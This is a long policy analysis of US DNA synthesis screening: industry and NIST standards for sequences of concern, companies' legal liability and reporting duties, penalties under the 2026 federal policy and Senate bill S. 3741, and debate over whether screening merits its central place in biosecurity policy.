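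They wanted industry to lead because they knew of no government effort in the United States, Britain or the European Union to build a database. They also feared that security-minded officials would set rules strict enough to hinder research, and that strict rules in one country would send customers to suppliers in another.

Beal and Alexanian noted that a company that flags too many sequences loses customers, while one that flags too few risks a penalty if a regulator later disagrees. Companies therefore have reason to oppose enforcement while the definition is vague. Once the large companies have adopted a clear standard, they have reason to want their competitors held to it.

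Sources differ on whether the SBRC has produced a finished standard. The summary says that by September 2025 it had released "enforcement ready" standards for viruses with pandemic potential and regulated toxins, and that companies could volunteer for outside testing from October. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the SBRC had issued neither test sets nor standards. The two accounts may differ on what counts as a standard, but providers could hardly have treated it as settled while specialists disagreed about whether it existed.

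Alexanian, Beal and others posted a preprint in March 2026 called "Developing a Standard Definition for Sequences of Concern". A common definition is also the SBRC's stated aim, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026). Epstein and colleagues describe the SBRC's work as "industry-led". If companies widely adopted the SBRC's definition, regulators would find it easier to copy than to replace.

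The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers an alternative in ISO 20688-2:2024, its standard on the quality of double-stranded synthetic DNA. The standard includes screening for sequences that encode harmful functions or that directly cause or increase toxicity or the ability to cause disease. It also requires companies to identify customers and check that their orders fit what they say about themselves. Mehta and Hopkins recommend aligning US rules with ISO standards, which would help companies that sell in several countries.

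ISO defines sequences of concern by their function, but companies still have to decide which sequences meet the definition. Seltzer and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, include ISO's standards among those that leave the meaning of "sequence of concern" unclear. The current version of the IGSC's protocol is also unclear, applying the term to "any sequence that can be misused to cause significant harm". That is broader than the federal definition, but too vague for an employee to use in deciding whether to flag an order.

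### A public or a secret list

Participants in EBRC's workshops also discussed a single central database. Supporters thought it would make companies' decisions more consistent and easier to defend, especially if the government endorsed it. But the government had neither the legal mandate nor the money to maintain one, and restrictions on what it could share would have made an official database less useful to companies. Software developers had spent years on their own databases and were unlikely to give them up.

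The participants concluded that shared criteria would do more for security in the near term than a database. When 40 of them rated possible criteria out of 5, the scale of the harm came first with an average of 4.4, just ahead of the type of harm. The relationship between regulated and unregulated species came last, with 2.6. There were good practical reasons to prefer criteria, but this choice also let the software companies keep their private databases.

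A central list would also raise the question of who could see it. An attacker would learn little from a database of regulated organisms' sequences, because those are already public. A shorter list of only the harmful sequences, with notes on what each one does, would be more useful to an attacker. If it also covered unregulated organisms, it could replace a difficult search through the scientific literature, and it might show which sequences companies were unlikely to notice.

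Developers differ in how openly they share their lists of dangerous sequences. IBBIS makes its database openly available with its free software and concentrates on known hazards. SecureDNA uses coded strings to hide its list from the companies that check orders against it. Godbold and colleagues raise the possibility of giving different groups more or less detailed versions, and ask whether access should extend beyond companies and the committees that oversee laboratory safety.

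Monrad and colleagues, at the funder Sentinel Bio, want policies and disclosures to preserve "strategic ambiguity", so that an attacker cannot easily tell which provider might let an order through. If every company used the same list, publishing it would show which sequences they all ignored, though not which companies were careless.

Secrecy also causes problems. An employee who cannot see why a sequence is on the list will struggle to explain a delay to a customer, and outside scientists cannot tell whether a sequence was removed because it was harmless or because checking it was expensive. Officials could let outsiders check their reasoning by publishing the criteria, and the reasons for adding or removing whole categories of sequence, without releasing the full list of dangerous sequences.

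### Expertise and self-interest

Companies and software developers have knowledge that a government list would need. They see what customers order and which harmless sequences are repeatedly flagged. Developers often find older scientific papers that lead them to add a sequence or change its description. No agency has records comparable to the companies' order histories. Seltzer and colleagues suggest that pooling these histories could show which commonly ordered sequences companies classify differently, and so which ones most need an official decision.

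Companies also pay for every unnecessary flag, whereas the public would bear most of the harm from a dangerous order that goes unflagged. An expert who deals with false alarms every day and has never seen an attack could easily set the threshold for flagging too high without meaning to cut costs. Officials are biased toward setting it too low, because they would be blamed for an attack and do not pay the reviewers.

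The record is mixed on whether companies have weakened the definition of a dangerous sequence. The consortium's 2017 protocol went beyond select agents, and in 2020 respondents to HHS generally agreed that screening should cover more than regulated organisms. But the 2024 exemption reduced companies' work, and the consortium's chair was among those who argued for it.

Gene synthesis companies are well placed to establish what a sequence does, such as encoding an enzyme that digests sugar, and a government that ignored them would probably produce a worse list of dangerous sequences. But they have no special authority to decide how to treat the roughly one in five of the IGSC's test sequences that experts could not classify. Further research will eventually settle some of those cases. Until then, someone has to choose between inconveniencing researchers and accepting an unknown risk, and that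 choice belongs with officials who answer to the public.

### NIST and the Commerce Department take over the list

Under the November 2026 policy, NIST will maintain the list and, according to NTI, the algorithm for determining what belongs on it. Companies that sell to federally funded buyers will therefore lose much of the freedom they had under the 2024 Framework to decide for themselves what to flag. They will also get an official answer to that question, which commenters had wanted since 2010.

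The change gives the government the mandate it lacked when EBRC held its workshops, but it may not come with funding. NIST developed its test sequences in a two-year pilot project whose funding was due to run out in 2025. A 2024 bill would have authorised $5 million a year for NIST's screening work until 2029, but Congress did not pass it. If NIST could not afford to update its list, the list would soon fall behind the research, and companies might go back to relying on the SBRC or their software suppliers.

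NIST will not start out neutral either. Three of its scientists co-wrote the case for a narrower definition, and it consulted IGSC members when drafting guidance for providers on the 2024 Framework. That experience should make its list more practical, and it also gives the companies' arguments a good chance of remaining influential after the transfer, whatever NIST decides about unstudied genes.

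S. 3741, the Senate bill on screening, would make the Commerce Department responsible for the list. According to Congress Docket, the department would coordinate its regulations with NIST, which is one of its agencies. Epstein and colleagues note that the bill singles out sequences "capable of creating pathogens with pandemic potential". That emphasis would suit a short list of the worst hazards, although the department could still write a long one.

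The bill would apply the list to the whole US market, so companies would have more reason to lobby over what is on it. It could also make their lobbying easier to see, because federal agencies normally have to publish proposed regulations, invite comments and respond to the main objections. OSTP did not say whose feedback led to the 2024 exemption, but if Commerce proposed a similar one, anyone could read the comments and see which companies had asked for it.

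## Companies' liability and their duty to report

No federal law requires every company to screen DNA orders, so US prosecutors cannot charge a company simply for failing to screen, but they can charge it over what it ships. Epstein and colleagues report that the consortium states in version 3 of its protocol that screening is not a legal duty, but that a provider is liable if it supplies certain regulated sequences to customers who are not authorised to have them. Companies therefore have a legal reason to screen and to care how officials define a dangerous sequence.

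### Select agents and exports

Some DNA is itself regulated as a select agent. The regulations cover genetic material that can directly produce certain infectious viruses or that encodes the working form of certain toxins. Anyone who makes, holds or transfers this material needs government authorisation. Section 175b of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to transfer a select agent to someone the sender knows or has "reasonable cause to believe" is not registered to have it. A company that ignores an obvious warning about a customer therefore takes a legal risk.

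But most flagged orders are legal to fill. The vaccine laboratory's gene from a regulated bacterium is not itself a select agent unless it encodes a listed toxin, so the company could sell it to a US customer without asking questions. The company may need a licence to send it abroad, because export rules cover genes from listed organisms that could "endow or enhance pathogenicity". Giving such material to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Wilful violations of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

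In 2023, HHS expanded its voluntary guidance beyond the organisms these laws control, so a company that follows the guidance investigates many orders it could legally ship without checking.

### The smallpox statute

Section 175c, the smallpox provision of 2004, worried the early gene companies more than any other law. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a minimum sentence of 25 years for violating it and allows a fine of up to $2 million. The minimum rises to 30 years for using the virus or threatening to use it, and to life if someone dies.

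The law's definition of "variola virus" includes any virus that can cause human smallpox and "any derivative of the variola major virus" that contains more than 85% of the gene sequence of either main form of variola. It was unclear how to measure the 85%. If it means a share of the genome, a single gene is far too short, because 85% of variola's 185,000 base pairs is about 157,000, or more than a hundred genes of the size the vaccine laboratory ordered. If it means similarity, the law might cover vaccinia, the vaccine virus. The federal biosecurity board recommended repealing the provision in December 2006.

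The Justice Department later removed much of the danger in an opinion requested by HHS, which feared that the law would deter vaccine research. *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) concludes that a "derivative" must be something people have produced from variola major or its components. Vaccinia and cowpox occur naturally, so they fall outside the definition however similar they are to variola. The opinion adds that even on the broadest reading, nobody then working with animal poxviruses could face prosecution, because the crime has to be "knowing" and scientists had not identified any virus that evolved from variola.

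This opinion came two years after the companies had formed their first consortium. In hindsight, the risk of prosecution was probably small, but with a minimum sentence of 25 years, even a small risk was a good reason to organise and lobby. Some worry remains, because courts do not have to follow the department's opinion and Congress has not repealed the provision.

### Why eight years

The eight-year period for keeping screening records is based on the statute of limitations for a different crime, possessing a biological agent without a protective, research or other peaceful reason. Most federal crimes have a five-year limit. A customer would normally be the one committing this crime, so companies keep the records mainly as evidence against customers.

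A company can still discard its records before the deadline for bringing charges, because possession can continue long after a sale. If a customer buys DNA in 2027 and still has the resulting agent in 2030, prosecutors would probably have until 2038 to bring charges, but the company could discard its records in 2035. Under the three-year minimum that HHS adopted in 2023, it could have discarded them in 2030.

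Supporters of keeping records longer also hope to deter crimes. In the open letter of June 2026, as published by GEN, the signatories argued that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know that investigators could trace it. But the same records could help or hurt the company in court, because they might show that an employee asked the right questions, or that an employee saw a warning and shipped the order anyway.

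### If victims sued

Lawyers and insurers have published little about whether victims of an attack could sue the company that supplied the DNA, and no US court appears to have decided such a case. Epstein and colleagues briefly note that the cost of checking customers could offset the potential liability from selling to a rare malicious one, and that some people expect standard checks to give the industry legal protection. They do not say how strong that protection would be, so the best guide is ordinary negligence law.

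Victims suing a gene synthesis company would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. The company would reply that the attacker caused them. Courts are often reluctant to hold a business liable for a stranger's crime, but less so if the business should have foreseen that particular danger. A consortium member would have trouble arguing that the misuse of synthetic DNA was unforeseeable, since the consortium exists partly to prevent it.

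Following the IGSC protocol would help the company's defence but would not settle the case, because courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked working radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry could be careless. The HHS guidance might carry more weight with a court because the companies did not write it.

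Either standard could also help the victims. If a consortium member promised expert review of every hit and then skipped it, the victims' lawyer could use the company's own standard against it. A company that had promised nothing would avoid that problem, but it would still have to explain why it did less than its competitors.

Under a legal mandate, a company that had passed federal tests would have good evidence that it took care. A company that had broken the rules would be hard to defend in court, because many states treat the violation of a safety law as negligence in itself. Regulations usually set a minimum, however, so a company could comply with all of them and still lose a lawsuit.

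In its October 2025 comments on AI regulation, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the White House science office to "clarify liability for biological harms" by creating an accreditation and certification programme at NIST. The request covered more than DNA companies. Certification would give a court a clearer measure of whether a company had taken reasonable care than the company's signed statement does, but making certification a complete defence would normally take legislation.

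### No safe harbour in the bills

As introduced, S. 3741, the screening bill from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar, had no "safe harbour", a clause that protects a company from liability if it follows certain rules. The bill would not stop victims from suing a compliant company or specify how much weight courts should give compliance. It would also replace the voluntary federal guidance on screening, so a company could not rely on looser advice.

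The bill comes closest to protecting companies by giving a grace period to those that fail an audit or a simulated attack. It does not say how long this period would last, and its enforcement clause cites a nonexistent subparagraph when referring to it. As introduced, the bill's "sandbox" provides only for testing, research and expert advice. It offers companies no protection, although Americans for Responsible Innovation presented it as free of immediate penalties.

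There is no clear evidence that the other House and Senate proposals include a safe harbour either. The official summary of Representative Eshoo's House bill covers screening rules and federal purchasing but not liability (Congress Docket, 2023). PolicySoup's page on H.R. 10197 does not mention liability, though it gives little more than the bill's title and committee.

Companies do not seem to have asked publicly for a safe harbour from lawsuits. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies, Ginkgo and the screening firm Aclid among the endorsers of S. 3741, which would let the attorney general sue companies and would not protect them from suits by anyone else. They may think federal certification would be a sufficient defence, or they may be asking for more protection in private. Still, if fear of lawsuits were a main reason they wanted a mandate, one would expect them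 to have said so when they endorsed the bill.

### Reporting a customer

Reporting began as voluntary. At a synthetic biology conference in Berkeley in May 2006, some participants proposed that DNA companies report suspicious orders to law enforcement, but attendees did not vote on the proposal. The companies' first consortium, formed that summer, then developed a reporting procedure with the FBI. Each company decided for itself when a customer was suspicious enough to report.

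Later policies added other places to report to. In a guide to the 2024 Framework written for makers of synthesis machines, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) listed the FBI's hotline, the Commerce Department for suspected export violations, and the federal cybersecurity agency for cyber incidents.

Epstein and colleagues call reporting a difficult step because companies need their customers' trust. A DNA order can reveal what a drug company is working on before it has applied for a patent. A mistaken report could bring federal agents to an innocent scientist's laboratory, and that scientist would probably switch suppliers. Banks have a similar problem when they report suspicious transactions, so Congress protected them from lawsuits over those reports. DNA companies do not appear to have equivalent federal protection.

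The 2026 policy takes part of the decision to report away from the company. According to NTI, verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will set standard timelines and procedures.

At the rates RAND forecast for Europe, 10,000 orders would produce 50 to 400 flags and at most 20 failures. If the systems reported every flag before anyone spoke to the customer, nearly all the reports would concern legitimate researchers, and the FBI would have to find the few that mattered.

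S. 3741 instead focuses on detecting split orders, which requires companies to share information. As introduced, it does not require companies to report customers to law enforcement, and it sets no period for keeping records, although the Commerce Department might add such rules.

### Sharing data between competitors

Sharing information with other companies raises more legal problems than calling the FBI. Customers do not want their supplier's competitors to know what they are buying. Sharing can also raise antitrust concerns, because an agreement between rivals to refuse a customer can look like an illegal boycott, and a shared customer list could help them divide the market.

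A neutral third party would reduce both risks. Specialists proposed one under the AI Action Plan, and S. 3741 would let either the Commerce Department or an independent organisation run the system. If the system sent back only a warning, the company could decide for itself whether to fill the order. The bill refers only to orders for possible sequences of concern, so it might not cover a customer who seemed dishonest but ordered something harmless.

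The bill's privacy protection is also narrow. It would exempt customer information from public records requests, which should stop a competitor from using one to obtain a drug company's orders. But it would not protect a DNA company from lawsuits by customers whose information it disclosed, and it contains no antitrust exemption. Congress had a model for both protections in a 2015 law that shielded companies from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats.

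### Who pays under the 2026 policy

The November 2026 policy has much stronger penalties than the 2024 Framework, but they fall mainly on the people who buy DNA. They come from Trump's order of May 2025, which told federal agencies to put several terms into every life science grant and research contract:

- The recipient must agree that complying with the rules is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This is a test under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.
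- A violation by a researcher may count as a violation by the researcher's employer or institution.
- Violators may lose their current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life science grants for up to five years.

The order was mainly about gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. A separate policy covers that research, and *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, lists much the same penalties for it. The White House therefore used one set of penalties for researchers who run risky experiments and for those who buy genes from a non-compliant company.

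Suppose a scientist with a $2 million federal grant uses a university credit card to buy a $120 gene from an uncertified supplier. An honest mistake would not be fraud, though the funding agency might still act. If university administrators knew about the purchase, or deliberately avoided finding out, and continued to claim grant money, the government could sue. Thompson Grants' *Be Careful What Certifications You Sign (Even Those You Don't Sign)* explains that the government can seek three times the funds it paid out. The university would argue that the government had lost at most $120. The government might argue that it would not have paid any of the grant, which would bring the claim to $6 million.

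The government would still have to prove in court that the requirement was material. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material, so the new grant term may not be enough. Private whistleblowers can also bring these cases on the government's behalf, so a disgruntled laboratory employee could start one. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), a law firm newsletter, reports that defendants are challenging whether such suits are constitutional. Most district courts have rejected the challenge, but a federal judge in Florida accepted it.

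Universities have good reason to watch purchases closely because one researcher's violation can count against everyone. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for institutional biosafety officers.

Suppliers face less direct pressure because they are not parties to their customers' grants, but they can still lose those customers' business. A company that failed NIST's tests would presumably be removed from the public list of approved suppliers that CITI Program describes. A supplier with its own federal research funding would also accept the grant terms. The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to submit a false claim, so a supplier that lied about its screening could be liable for what its customers then told the government.

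S. 3741 would put most of the burden on suppliers. It would require federally funded buyers to use compliant suppliers, but its civil penalties would apply only to violations of the screening rules.

| What happens | 2026 National Policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| A grantee buys from an unapproved supplier | The grantee and institution may lose funding for up to five years | Breaks the purchasing rule, with no civil penalty in the bill |
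| A supplier to grantees fails to screen | Probable loss of approved status | Up to $750,000 for a company |
| A supplier lies about its screening | Possible False Claims Act case | Up to $750,000 for a company |
| A supplier with only private customers does not screen | No penalty | Up to $750,000 for a company |

This division benefited the companies, but limits on presidential power explain it more simply than lobbying does. A president can attach conditions to federal money by executive order, but generally needs Congress to authorise fines on private companies. In his order, Trump acknowledged this problem by telling officials to propose legislation if they lacked the authority to extend screening beyond federally funded research.

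## Whether screening's merits explain its place in policy

Companies, specialists and people worried about AI may all have supported screening because it is the best control available. In that case, officials would probably have chosen it without pressure from the companies. This explanation holds only if screening is better than the alternatives and officials had some reason to think so when they chose it.

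### Where a sequence becomes a molecule

Anyone can download the sequence of a virus, and officials can do little to prevent it. The sequence is harmless until someone makes the DNA, and many laboratories pay a company to make it. The company then learns who the customer is and what DNA they want.

According to Mehta and Hopkins, the federal biosecurity board recommended in 2006 concentrating on the point where a customer orders synthetic DNA and a digital sequence becomes physical. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI-designed proteins, and *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis "a key choke point" for these proteins.

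Officials therefore had a sound argument early on for watching DNA orders, and it came from a board that did not sell DNA. The argument shows that orders are a good place to intervene, but not that they are the best place, which would require comparing them with others.

### Sentinel Bio's comparison

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder, published such a comparison on 25 February 2026 in "Why we're doubling down on synthesis screening", by staff members Janika Schmitt and Joshua Monrad. They compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other physical control points, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets (the ventilated enclosures in which scientists handle microbes).

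Sentinel's staff summarised the work that June in the DNA strategy that IFP published. They started from an earlier RAND report and spent several months extending it with a biosecurity consultancy and three research contractors. They concluded that none of the alternatives was as promising as synthetic DNA, and gave three reasons:

- Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. Restricting a more specialised input, such as a particular kind of laboratory mouse, would affect only some pathogens.
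- A DNA order reveals more about the buyer's purpose than an order for ordinary equipment does. Almost every biology laboratory buys pipettes, but few need genes from smallpox.
- Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so a fairly small number of companies in a few countries supply it. Nobody can easily improvise a substitute at home, as hobbyists do with the broth for growing bacteria.

These are good reasons, but the June summary has no scores or ranking, so outsiders cannot tell how close the other candidates came. Sentinel also had a stake in the answer, because it funds work on screening software, a shared system for verifying customers and tests of DNA companies. The words "doubling down" suggest that it was already committed. But Sentinel would waste its own money by backing a weak control, so it had some reason to want an honest answer.

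The comparison was also limited to physical control points, so it did not test screening against vaccines, hospital preparations or limits on AI models. In the same strategy, Sentinel's staff call vaccines, antibody drugs and protective equipment the long-term solution, and recommend DNA screening to gain time until enough people have them.

Even among physical controls, synthetic DNA was not clearly the best target. The strategy says that the research "surfaced live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint", because someone who already has a living pathogen does not have to build one. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no alternative was as promising. But US law already controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, so Sentinel may have seen more room to improve controls on DNA orders.

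The third reason may not last. Up to five times as many companies make oligos as make gene-length DNA. By November 2026, Monrad and colleagues had called gene-length screening "insufficient as a standalone safeguard" because methods for assembling oligos had improved.

The 2026 comparison may show that officials chose well, but it can't explain why they adopted screening, because it appeared two decades after the federal board's recommendation. The best comparison available to them in 2010 was the 2007 options study, which made no recommendation.

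### How many companies have to screen

An obvious weakness of screening is that a buyer refused by one company can try another. In 2025 Sentinel's staff and Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, estimated how much this matters. They modeled an imaginary attacker's progress through a series of steps, each with its own probability. The attacker may give up before ordering anything, find a company that does not screen, or be caught by one that does. An attacker who fails but escapes the police can try again.

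In the model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% has almost no benefit. The benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50 or 60%, and Sentinel chose 80% as its target. The results depend on assumed probabilities, such as how likely an attacker is to be put off, because nobody has data on attackers of this kind.

IFP supports the argument with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. But this example fits the model badly, because in the model low coverage is nearly useless. The difference is probably that a thief cannot tell which cars have a transmitter, whereas a DNA buyer may be able to find out which companies screen.

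This is why Sentinel's staff want to preserve "strategic ambiguity" and warn against publishing lists of companies that screen. Yet the November 2026 policy relies on a public list of approved suppliers, because grantees have to know which suppliers they may use. A law covering every company in a country would avoid this problem, because buyers would have to assume that any company there might screen.

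The expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened does not show that the United States and its suppliers have reached the 80% target, because the target is a share of companies, not orders. A few large firms could screen most of the world's orders while most small firms screened none, and an attacker would look for the small firms.

If the model is roughly right, it weakens the case that screening's merits explain its place in policy. Sentinel's staff conclude that gradual voluntary adoption "won't deliver real security". The merits of screening DNA orders may explain why officials chose orders as the point of control, but not why they then relied on voluntary screening for fourteen years. The officials' practical reasons for avoiding a mandate explain that better.

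### Skills that do not come in the tube

The most thorough objection to the focus on DNA comes from *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014), by three social scientists at King's College London. It examines five "myths" about synthetic biology, meaning assumptions that influence policy and are misleading but not completely false. One is that cheap, mail-order DNA will make it easy for terrorists to create biological weapons. The researchers had attended scientific and security meetings for years, and they discussed a draft with 23 scientists, policy experts and others at a workshop in London.

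Their main argument concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. An amateur biology group in Manchester found that the hardest part of one experiment was using a pipette, which its more experienced members said had taken them weeks to learn. Student teams in an international competition tended to leave laboratory work to members already trained in biology, because the others did not have time to catch up. Professionals often fail too. The team that made poliovirus in 2002 depended on a delicate step that required local craft skill, and the published protocol did not show how difficult that step was.

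Jefferson and colleagues distinguish between having a genome's worth of DNA and having a working virus. Someone at their workshop compared biology to aircraft manufacture. Engineers build planes from standard, well-understood parts, but having such parts does not enable a member of the public to build and fly one.

If Jefferson and colleagues are right, screening could prevent only a limited number of attacks, because most untrained people would fail even if a company sent them the DNA. A capable state or group could make its own DNA. Screening would then matter mainly for people who have the training to use dangerous DNA but no good way to make it. That group may be small, though it could include some of the most worrying people, such as a skilled scientist acting alone.

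Jefferson and colleagues also offer an explanation for screening's popularity that does not depend on its merits. The way people describe a threat influences which solutions they consider. Security experts and leading synthetic biologists described this threat as a matter of access to materials and information, and paid less attention to skills and institutions. Once officials accepted that description, controlling the sale of DNA was an obvious response. Drew Endy, George Church and several DNA companies helped spread the description in a 2007 article they published together. Industry could therefore have influenced policy without asking for any particular rule.

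Some of the 2014 evidence is now out of date. Jefferson and colleagues pointed out that the price of gene synthesis had hardly changed from about 30 cents per base pair since 2008, and doubted that it would keep falling. It has since fallen below 10 cents.

AI is the greater challenge to their argument, because a model may be able to guide a novice through work that once required a teacher. Active Site ran a randomised trial, partly funded by Sentinel, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks doing laboratory experiments. Access to mid-2025 language models did not substantially help them with the full set of tasks involved in making a virus, but participants with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence that the barrier still holds.

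An open letter of June 2026, quoted by Fortune (2026), warned that the knowledge barriers might erode. If they do, controlling access to DNA will matter more, because anyone who obtains it will face fewer other obstacles to making a weapon. But AI could also weaken screening. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI systems able to carry out long tasks on their own may leave many current screening procedures inadequate unless companies update them.

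### Three views of the risk

Epstein and colleagues sort opinion about screening into three schools. People in the low-risk school consider screening requirements "largely performative" because institutions that use synthetic DNA already have safety rules, including those attached to National Institutes of Health grants. Those in the moderate-risk school value screening because it protects the gene synthesis industry, which the wider biotechnology economy needs. They argue that standard checks would give companies some defence against liability and make them more willing to invest. Those in the high-risk school fear that biotechnology and AI will let a malicious person engineer a pandemic, and they want universal, sophisticated screening.

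Only the high-risk school's case for screening depends on the claim that it could prevent a catastrophe. Someone in the moderate school could support screening mainly because it is good for business, even if the chance of an attack were small. Broad support for screening therefore does not show broad agreement that it works.

The low-risk objection is weak against a law that covers everyone, because people working alone are outside the oversight that comes with federal grants. It is stronger against the policy the White House adopted in November 2026, which directly binds only federally funded buyers, most of whom already work under that oversight. The policy can still improve security if it leads suppliers to screen all their customers. Mehta and Hopkins cite Casagrande's estimate that about 75% of US life science research is federally funded, so the policy may have considerable reach, although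 the federally funded share of DNA orders could differ.

Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security does not fully belong to any of the schools. After the 2026 policy appeared, she called screening necessary but only one tool among many, 王 reports. She worried that the government's attention to synthetic DNA left other routes to a dangerous pathogen open, and wanted more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. In 2010, she had made a similar point about other ways of obtaining pathogens.

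David Relman, who led the federal board's work on synthetic DNA in 2006, and RAND have both argued that AI companies must act as well. In an August 2026 report, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). They include tighter controls at AI companies, protection for biological software and data, and limits on access to materials. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack is less worth attempting if it would do little damage.

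These specialists all accept screening, but they dispute that it should come first or that adopting it deals with most of the danger.

### How well companies screen

How well screening works depends on how companies carry it out. *Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024) reports interviews with 18 companies. The companies described a "zero-trust" approach, in which they treat every purchase as potentially dangerous until they have checked the sequence and the customer. But they differed in how sensitive their screening was, how they ran it and whether they evaluated it. Epstein and colleagues report that Kane and Parker blamed these differences on the lack of standard oversight. Interviews are a good way to learn about a company's procedures, but a company that often ignores them has little reason to say so.

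A purchasing test the same year made screening look much worse. Of 38 companies, 36 were willing to supply DNA that the researchers thought screening should have stopped. The IGSC, whose members included 12 of the companies, called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly.

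If the IGSC is right, the test is weaker evidence of how companies would treat a stranger. The reply also shows how much depends on customer checks, which specialists have studied less than sequence checks. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the work on the 2010 guidance, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group had more expertise in what people were ordering than in why. It developed lists of sequences but did "much less" about customers' intentions. He would now include people who understand logistics and the relationships between sellers and buyers. His account suggests that the guidance was strongest on the subjects its writers knew best, which were not necessarily those that posed the greatest risk.

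Sentinel's staff say that several unpublished studies support the view that screening across the industry is inadequate. They worked with EBRC on one of these studies and reviewed evidence from two others. The researchers kept the results private to avoid exposing particular weaknesses. This precaution is sensible, but it means the public has to trust people who already favour a mandate.

Tests of software are easier to interpret than purchasing tests, but they measure something narrower. To establish a baseline for accuracy, the IGSC working group that later became the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium asked four software developers to classify sequences from three groups of controlled organisms, one each of viruses, bacteria and fungi. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how the developers compared results and settled conflicts by discussion. They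 found that their programs took quite different approaches, and that the legal lists of pathogens often did not make clear whether a gene was controlled. But when developers decide the right answers together, a program can score well by agreeing with the others, even if all of them are wrong.

NIST's comparison of screening tools, published in 2025, had a similar difficulty, because developers and NIST at first disagreed about which sequences the programs should flag. Mehta and Hopkins nonetheless call the results encouraging, but caution that without reliable ways to measure performance, a screening mandate could become a compliance exercise with little security value. The 2024 Framework came close to being such an exercise because it lacked NIST standards.

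A 2025 study in *Science* found that AI protein-design tools could produce sequences that some screening programs failed to flag. Scientists from Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and several screening firms co-wrote the study and helped improve the programs before it appeared. According to slides by James Diggans of Twist, Microsoft brought the problem to the IGSC, whose members then worked on it with Microsoft. Microsoft compares the response to how software companies repair security flaws.

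This is probably the best example of the companies improving screening. They helped confirm the finding and correct the problem, though they could have disputed the finding, as the IGSC did with the purchasing test. The consortium also gave Microsoft one place to reach many competing firms, which no government agency then offered.

None of these studies measures whether screening prevents attacks. IFP notes that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. That may be because screening deterred someone, or because nobody capable has tried. The case for screening therefore depends on reasoning about what an attacker would need, supported by tests of how often the checks work.

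### Who produces the evidence

Most of the people who study screening have a stake in it. Sentinel paid for the comparison of control points and supported EBRC's tests of companies, as EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* states. The developers who built the IGSC test set make the kind of software it tests. Kevin Flyangolts of the screening firm Aclid co-wrote NIST's comparison. Even the critical purchasing test had an author, Kevin Esvelt, who founded the non-profit behind the screening system SecureDNA.

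DNA companies benefit when tests show that current screening works, advocates of a mandate benefit when tests show that it fails, and sellers of screening software can use either result. The studies are most convincing where people with different interests agree, as they did about the need for common standards.

But hardly any of these people would gain from finding that screening is a poor use of effort. Economists comparing it with hospital funding, or sociologists such as those at King's College, might be more willing to conclude this. Their work has featured much less in the recent policy debate.

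Claims can also gain authority as they pass from one publication to another. In a journal article, Mehta and Hopkins write that "researchers maintain" that DNA synthesis is still the key point for intercepting misuse, citing Sentinel's February 2026 post. Readers could easily take this for a finding by independent scientists, but it is the conclusion of a funder explaining its own strategy.

The field is also small. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, so ten publications in favour of screening may represent far fewer than ten independent judgements.

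### Who spoke for the alternatives

Medical preparedness also had organised support, so a lack of support for alternatives does not fully explain screening's success. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group founded in 2014, has pressed for broad defences against biological threats for over a decade, most recently at length in *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024). Mehta and Hopkins count the commission among the political forces that helped screening. But preparedness needs a large and continuing budget, whereas a screening rule leaves most of the cost with companies and their customers.

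Limits on AI models also have organised supporters, including Anthropic and some of the groups that campaign for screening, but those supporters faced an administration that preferred light regulation of AI.

Laboratory oversight is the most useful comparison, because President Trump's order of May 2025 tightened it without obvious support from the researchers subject to it. Supportive companies made screening easier to adopt, but the order shows that the federal government can impose a control even when those who must comply gain nothing from it.

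Specialists who consider the whole problem usually recommend several of these measures together. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, places screening alongside the governance of AI models, laboratory regulation, detection and medical response. The main difference between screening and the other measures is that the screening proposal was more complete when officials wanted one. A private standard already existed, and companies were willing to screen.

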